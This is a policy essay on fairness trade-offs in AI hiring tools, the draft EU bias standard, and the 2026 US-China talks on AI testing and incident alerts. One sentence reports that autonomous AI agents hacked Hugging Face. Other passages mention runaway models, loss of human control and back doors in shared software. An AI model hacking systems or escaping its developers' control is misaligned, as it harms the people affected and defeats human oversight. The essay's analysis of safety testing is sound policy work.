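For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published the formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If precision and the miss rate are the same in both groups, the last two factors are the same too, so the false alarm rates must differ whenever the groups' true rates, and therefore p/(1 − p), differ. In that case, a tool can equalize at most two of the measures unless it never recommends an unqualified person or never finds a qualified one.

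Better engineering can shrink the gap by reducing errors, but until the errors disappear, someone has to choose which measures to equalize. In the table, the tool's results for group A are the same as above, with 400 of 500 recommendations correct.

| Made equal to group A | Recommended from B | Precision in B | Miss rate in B | False alarm rate in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 200 | 80% | 20% | 5% |
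| Miss rate and false alarm rate | 320 | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Number recommended | 500 | 40% at best | 0% at best | 37.5% at best |

If precision is equal across groups, an employer can trust a recommendation equally whichever group the person comes from. If miss and false alarm rates are equal, equally qualified people have the same chance of being recommended in both groups. Recommending equal numbers from each group may appeal to someone who thinks the gap in qualifications is itself the result of injustice. Engineers can calculate the trade-offs of each choice, but they have no formula for deciding which idea of fairness is right.

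The effect of an error also depends on how the system is used. An unqualified applicant gains from being wrongly selected for an interview, but an honest person whom a fraud detector flags may lose a benefit. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica examined COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would commit another crime. Among defendants in one Florida county who were not charged with a new offense within two years, the program had rated 45 percent of Black people as higher risk, compared with 23 percent of white people. The program's developer answered that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups.

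### What the bias draft leaves to companies

Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that the draft standard prEN 18283 acknowledges that a system cannot do best on every fairness measure at once. The developer must identify groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's charter of rights, and then choose and justify a measure for each risk. It must also set limits on the errors it will tolerate before it runs the tests, and record these choices in a "bias profile." Two companies with similar hiring tools could therefore choose different measures and limits, and both comply. According to DIN, the draft's scope even includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification."

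The draft is stricter about uncertainty, because a developer has to show that its system is acceptable and authorities don't presume that it is. This protects applicants better than the exhaust rules protected people who breathe the fumes, but it demands a lot of data. Suppose a company tolerates a gap of 5 percentage points between two groups' miss rates, and its tool misses 20 percent of qualified people in both groups. If the company tests 50 qualified people from each group and measures no gap, the 95 percent interval still extends to 16 points, the same difficulty as in the trial of novices. Bringing this down to 5 points would take about 500 qualified people from each group, and few companies will have records of that many qualified deaf applicants. A company could collect more data, but widening its tolerance or merging deaf people into a larger group would cost less and make a problem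 harder to see.

### Harms that nobody counts

Small groups are one example of what can be lost through commensuration, which means expressing different qualities in a common unit. In *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens argue that whatever does not fit the unit becomes easy to treat as irrelevant. One of their cases is a dam in Arizona that would have flooded the land of a Yavapai community. Planners could put a price on the land, but the Yavapai regarded it as part of who they were and objected to pricing it at all.

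Much of what fundamental rights protect is similarly hard to count. A test of facial recognition at a protest can count wrongly identified marchers, but not the people who stayed home because of the cameras. JTC 21 is working on a document about assessing effects on fundamental rights, but Portail Qualité lists it as a technical report, which gives information but sets no requirements.

The best reply is that people often fail to notice a harm until someone counts it. The campaign group Global Witness placed job advertisements on Facebook without targeting either sex. Napolitano reports that in France, women made up 93 percent of those shown the ads for preschool teachers and 6 percent of those shown the ads for mechanics. The Dutch human rights institute and the French equality regulator both found discrimination. Meta, Facebook's owner, rejected the French ruling and said its system shows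 ads to the people most likely to be interested. No individual woman could have known which ads she wasn't seeing, and a general assurance from the company would have been hard to contest. As in Theodore Porter's account, the figures limited discretion, and they gave outsiders something to check.

Lawmakers can also make more harms countable. Many companies cannot test for ethnic bias because they don't know their applicants' ethnicity, which European privacy law protects as sensitive data. The July 2026 regulation widens an exception that lets companies use such data to find and correct bias, if no other data will do. It also forbids them to pass the data to anyone else and requires them to delete it once they have corrected the bias. These protections are sensible, but they prevent outside researchers from repeating the company's calculation.

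### When the measure replaces the concept

Even when people count a harm, it may not be the one they meant to count. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach point out that nobody can observe qualities such as creditworthiness or fairness directly. Engineers choose a stand-in, which the system's users may then mistake for the quality itself. This is a failure of construct validity, and a fairness test can miss it.

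Their examples include a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. The program predicted each patient's costs and used them as a measure of need. Hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that correcting this would raise the share of automatically selected patients who were Black from about 18 to 47 percent. The program predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who checked only its cost predictions would have found little wrong.

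The hiring example has the same weakness. The tool's developer probably learned who was "qualified" from managers' ratings of past employees. If managers underrated people in group B, the true share of qualified people in that group is above 20 percent, and every figure for the group in the table is wrong.

Jacobs and Wallach recommend checking whether a measure covers the whole concept, whether it agrees with other measures of the same thing, and what happens when people act on it. Obermeyer's team made the second check when it compared the program's scores with patients' medical records. It could do so because the program had recorded its scores, whereas a doctor's private impression of who needed help would have been much harder to audit. The European draft requires companies to justify their measures, which lets an assessor ask such questions, though for most high-risk systems the assessor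 works for the developer.

### The tool and the office around it

Suppose the measure is sound and the tool recommends 80 percent of the qualified people in each group. Managers then interview 90 percent of the people it recommends from group A, but 60 percent of those from group B. A qualified person has a 72 percent chance of an interview in group A and a 48 percent chance in group B, even though the software passes its test.

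In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019), Andrew Selbst, danah boyd and colleagues call this mistake the framing trap. Engineers test the software in isolation, but the fairness people care about also depends on everything around it. A related trap is assuming that a tool that was fair in one setting will be fair in another. Napolitano reports that the European draft requires testing a system's data and output but only recommends testing its real-world effects. The Commission's review criteria also favor requirements about the product itself.

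This boundary is practical because a developer can't supervise every customer's managers, and companies can sell a tool across Europe only if its approval doesn't depend on each office that buys it. A test before sale can also catch a faulty tool before it rejects anyone. Other laws cover part of what the test leaves out, since the AI Act gives employers duties too and rejected applicants can still sue for discrimination. This arrangement works better if someone also measures results after the sale, as European authorities now do with car exhaust. Requiring large employers to test outcomes would be a modest extension of the draft.

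### Who writes the standards

Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that standards bodies would do much of the real rule-making, although they had little experience with fundamental rights and industry had far more influence in them than the public. Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt developed the argument in *Three pathways for standardisation and ethical disclosure by default* (2024), arguing that a standards body lacks the democratic authority to answer questions of value itself, but leaves the hard questions to developers if it writes down only what everyone already accepts. The bias draft seems to have left those questions to developers.

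People disagree about how strong industry is in JTC 21. *Bias baked in* (2025), by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, describes the standards bodies as heavily skewed towards the tech industry. The Commission cites a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter because the questionnaire's results are on a platform closed to the public, the committee's member list shows only which national body appointed each expert, and an "independent" may be a consultant with industry clients.

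The Commission defends industry's "central" role by arguing that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It rejected applying the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups to standard-setting because they would exclude AI developers. It also gives other participants modest funding. The trade union confederation, for example, receives an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work. National standards bodies, not these groups, vote on the standards.

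The Commission could write technical rules itself if the standards fail, but it told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to. More political control would not necessarily protect people better, since officials from the member states more than doubled the exhaust limit through the conformity factor. Private drafters also face some checks. Anyone can comment on a draft during the public enquiry, and the European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a published standard. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of November 25, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission meaningfully reviews the standards' substance. She also suggested ways for the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open. If two rival states agreed on an AI test, they would have no common parliament, court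 or ombudsman to hear complaints about it.

Laux and his co-authors propose that standards should require developers to test their systems and publish the results, so that people with a better claim to decide, such as those where a system will operate, can make the value judgments. The bias draft partly follows this approach. The developer has to write down which measure it chose, why, and how much error it accepts, but Napolitano reports that only the company and the authorities see the bias profile. If developers had to publish the profile, a rejected applicant could at least find out which of the three measures the hiring tool was meant to equalize.

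## The 2026 talks between the United States and China on testing AI models

The United States and China were only beginning to discuss testing AI models in 2026, and they have no common legal system like the one within which European Union members argue about AI standards. By early December they had agreed to hold a regular dialogue and to warn each other of AI incidents, but they had not agreed on any test.

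### From Beijing to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the agencies on both sides, reports that the Geneva talks did not continue after the American administration changed, mainly because generalist officials ran them rather than institutions with technical skill and authority over advanced models.

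The subject came up again when President Trump visited President Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. China announced a new AI dialogue as a formal result of the visit, but the United States issued no matching statement. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two sides discussed the idea in May but did not formalize it. On September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who ran the trade talks that led to the dialogue, told reporters that the dialogue now existed. He added that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work.

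Xi came to Washington four days later. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). But China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) that Xi told Trump AI must stay under human control and the two countries could jointly prevent its misuse.

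After the visit, both governments announced the dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The American statement uses "super intelligence," Trump's preferred term. The Chinese statement uses AI, even though the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

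Bessent went further in a speech on November 10, saying the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release," according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This is the closest either government has publicly come to shared testing, but it was an American expectation, and each country would still have its own tests if they exchanged practices.

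The leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favored at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what they would be. The next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced that the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI.

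Neither claim appears in the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), in which Xi calls for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The account doesn't contradict what Trump and Bessent said, and such accounts often leave things out. But it would be hard to hold China to a promise that only the United States has announced.

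| Subject | Who has announced it | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| A regular AI dialogue | both governments | who takes part and what they discuss |
| A channel for AI incidents | both governments | which incidents count, who calls whom, and how soon |
| Exchanging test practices | Bessent, as an expectation | which tests, and in how much detail |
| Minimum guardrails | Trump | what "minimum" means |
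| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent | what counts as involvement |

Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the military understanding will work. Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November, but neither seems to have announced that it took place. They may have counted the leaders' own conversation as that session. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

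### Which incident would trigger an alert

The incident channel is the firmest result so far, and it needs a specification too. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, called for clear conditions for when one side should contact the other. His colleague Sun Chenghao wanted the two sides to name the responsible departments and agree on which incidents require notification.

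In July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, acting autonomously, hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. American officials would have had to call Beijing about the hack if the rule covered any loss of human control, but they could have decided it was a domestic matter if the rule covered only threats to the other country's national security.

The two sides would also need a rule for when to call each other about an incident they do not yet understand. Suppose officials think there is a 30 percent chance that a runaway model, rather than a criminal gang, is behind an attack. If they wait until they are sure, the warning may come too late, but calling on any suspicion will raise many false alarms, and each call may reveal a weakness to a rival.

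Sun argues that the channel requires only that both countries accept they are vulnerable, not that they trust each other. This is persuasive for accidents, since neither country gains if the other mistakes a malfunction for an attack. It is less persuasive for deliberate attacks, because a government that had ordered one could use the channel to call it an accident. Lim and Kok also point to the poor record of earlier direct lines. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Much of the relevant information also belongs to companies, which have no part in the arrangement so far, and a government cannot pass on an incident that a company has not reported to it.

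### The rivalry around the talks

The United States kept adding restrictions during the talks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further limit China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. On the day of the meeting, Trump said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it. Bessent said afterwards that the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

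The US government also accused Chinese companies of copying American models. Around the time of the May summit, a White House memo described "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). In September, three American agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of training their models on the output of American ones, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Chinese government called the accusation "groundless."

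The Chinese government presents itself as the side more willing to cooperate. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries should learn from each other's strengths, "not guard against each other." George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, told Lim and Kok that China regards the American "zero sum" attitude as the main problem. To the Chinese government, it can look as if the United States wants to learn about the dangers of Chinese models while denying China the chips to improve them. In Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, former US officials give this suspicion some support by recommending the talks partly because they would give the United States insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

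The Chinese government says it takes AI safety seriously, but it has objected to measures that could stop China from catching up. A shared test that blocked only the most capable models would currently affect mostly American companies, while a limit on further development could keep China in second place. Either government could therefore support a test for reasons that have little to do with safety.

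China could offer to do more on safety in return for chips. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that the United States should walk away from this offer, because making AI safe takes a sustained effort that a government will not make as a half-hearted concession. States do trade unrelated concessions in other negotiations, and even a reluctant government can keep its nuclear tests under 150 kilotons. But a reluctant safety program may meet every formal requirement without finding any safety problems.

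### Four risks of working with a rival

Bucknall and colleagues ask which kinds of technical safety work rivals could share without harming themselves. They consider four risks. Joint work might make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help the rival catch up, or expose secrets about other sensitive technology, such as weapons. It might also give the rival a chance to do damage, for example by hiding a back door in software the two countries build together.

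They consider these risks in four areas of cooperation: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. They find verification research and shared protocols more suitable than joint evaluations or shared infrastructure. Verification research looks for ways to check claims about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it, ideally without exposing the system. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as one for reporting incidents. Neither requires a government to hand over its knowledge of weapons, as a joint evaluation might, or to run a rival's code.

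Bucknall and colleagues also warn that protocols may be more politicized, which would make it harder to depoliticize testing by agreeing on procedures. For example, a procedure for reporting incidents reveals few secrets, but it has to define an incident, and the two governments may disagree on the definition for political reasons.

Two earlier cases show how rivals have limited what they revealed to each other. In the early 1960s the United States told the Soviet Union how its basic locks against unauthorized nuclear detonation worked, because the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons were built. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed aircraft over one another's territory, allowed only agreed sensors with a fixed resolution, and the host could inspect the plane first or supply its own. A foreign AI tester could similarly work on the host's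 computers with software that the host had examined, but the tester would then have to make sure that the host had not tampered with the computers.

Researchers have cooperated more easily than governments. Since 2017, American AI safety researchers have had more co-authors from China than from any other foreign country, although most American papers in the field have no foreign co-author.

### How a test can give away a secret

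A test for a dangerous capability partly describes the danger. If American officials wrote questions to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would concentrate on the steps where attackers usually fail, since help with the easy steps adds little. A rival who saw the questions would learn which steps are hard, and the answer key would explain how to get past them.

A test's pass mark can also reveal information. If a government worries only when a model can break into a certain type of network, a rival may infer that weaker attacks would fail. The White House order of June 2026 on advanced AI therefore sets up a classified benchmark for hacking ability, according to Asia Society. Developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release so that it can run the test. This makes Bessent's promise harder to keep, because his officials could not show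 China the American test most relevant to an exchange on testing before release.

Testers could keep the questions secret and report only scores, but even scores reveal something about the questions. A developer could submit two versions of a model that differ only in their knowledge of one laboratory technique. If the first reliably scores 40 out of 100 and the second 43, the developer learns that the test covers the technique. Testers could round the scores or limit the number of submissions, but developers would then learn less about how to make their models safer.

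Sheehan adds that working out how to test for a capability can come close to working out how to build it. But he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable. The principle is sensible, but nobody has a common scale for safety and capability, so officials would have to judge each technique without such percentages.

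Governments can sometimes share a safeguard without sharing the test behind it. Since April 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories have tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks in a Top Secret setting. They and the company also developed a filter that detects dangerous nuclear requests, and they are sharing the method with other developers. Asia Society suggests that weapons of mass destruction may be a promising early subject for exchanges with China, since neither government wants third parties to gain knowledge of these weapons. Bucknall and colleagues see a danger that exchanges on this subject would expose secrets. The two views are compatible if the countries exchange methods for building filters but keep their weapons questions secret.

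### Parallel tests or a common certificate

Sheehan calls his proposal "AI safety in parallel." Each country would test its own models to avoid a disaster at home, whatever the other did. The dialogue would help them share warnings and testing methods. American officials could not simply trust Chinese assurances, but by asking detailed questions they could often tell whether their counterparts had thought seriously about a risk. The two countries could learn from each other, since the United States has more experience with technical safety research and China has more with compulsory registration and testing. Sheehan treats binding agreements as a bonus and admits that the approach may not be enough.

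*How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes a more ambitious plan. A neutral standards body would write tests for the dangers of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorized auditors would apply these tests to every model, including Chinese models with published weights, and certify those that passed. The United States could require cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face to host only certified foreign models. China might set up a similar system or rely on the American one.

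MacCarthy wants to stop the United States and China from banning each other's models. American companies use Chinese models widely, so a ban would be costly. A common certificate would let them keep using a Chinese model that had passed. Parallel testing would not guarantee this, because neither government would have to accept the other's result.

| | Parallel testing | Common certificate |
|---|---|---|
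| Who chooses the tests | each government | a neutral body |
| Whose results count | each country's own, at home | those of authorized auditors, in both countries |
| What the countries must share | warnings and methods | tests, and access to models |
| Main weakness | neither side can rely on the other's restraint | the two sides must agree on who is neutral |

The certificate would face obstacles that have already appeared in simpler fields. The FCC has voted to stop accepting radio tests from Chinese laboratories, so the United States would probably reject Chinese AI auditors too. China is unlikely to rely on an American system when one of CAISI's official goals is American dominance of international standards. The certificate would also provide little information about a model with published weights once someone had retrained it.

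The models may also become harder to access. American companies officially bar users in China, and MacCarthy reports that Beijing is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. CAISI has been able to test Chinese models without permission because their developers published the weights. If China stops publishing the weights of its best models, American testers will need a kind of access that Chinese testers have not been offered.

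Parallel testing avoids most of these problems, and it fits dangers that a country has its own reasons to prevent, such as a model that escapes its developer's control. It fits less well when a test result implies that a country should give up an advantage. If an American test showed that a new model was too dangerous to develop further, the US government would want to know whether China would stop at the same point, and it could not learn that by exchanging testing methods.

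### Who would negotiate and run the tests

According to Asia Society, a more immediate obstacle is that, in both governments, the officials who know how to test advanced models are usually not the ones with the power to act on the results. A lasting arrangement would require combining technical testing with national security, industrial policy, diplomacy and access to the top leadership, and neither government has an institution that does this.

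In the United States, CAISI has the most testing experience but cannot block a release, and companies work with it voluntarily. The NSA has more influence but is an intelligence agency, which makes it an awkward partner for China. The Treasury has the president's confidence but only a small staff working on the subject. In China, several ministries, the internet regulator, the security services and a network of technical institutes all have a claim to the issue, but none is clearly in charge of evaluating the most advanced models. Chinese regulators can make companies submit to testing, but they built their system mainly to control the content AI gives the public.

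This helps to explain why summits have produced promises but no procedures. But it may not be an independent cause, since governments can create an agency or give an existing one more power when they want to. The United States and the Soviet Union had capable nuclear laboratories for decades, but they jointly measured each other's explosions only once their leaders wanted to settle the dispute. Asia Society itself accepts that mistrust and competition remain fundamental.

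It predicts that the talks will take at least one to two years and produce technical exchanges, political oversight and narrow confidence-building measures. Test questions can go out of date much faster, so the two sides might do better to start with rules for writing, checking and replacing tests than with a fixed set of questions.
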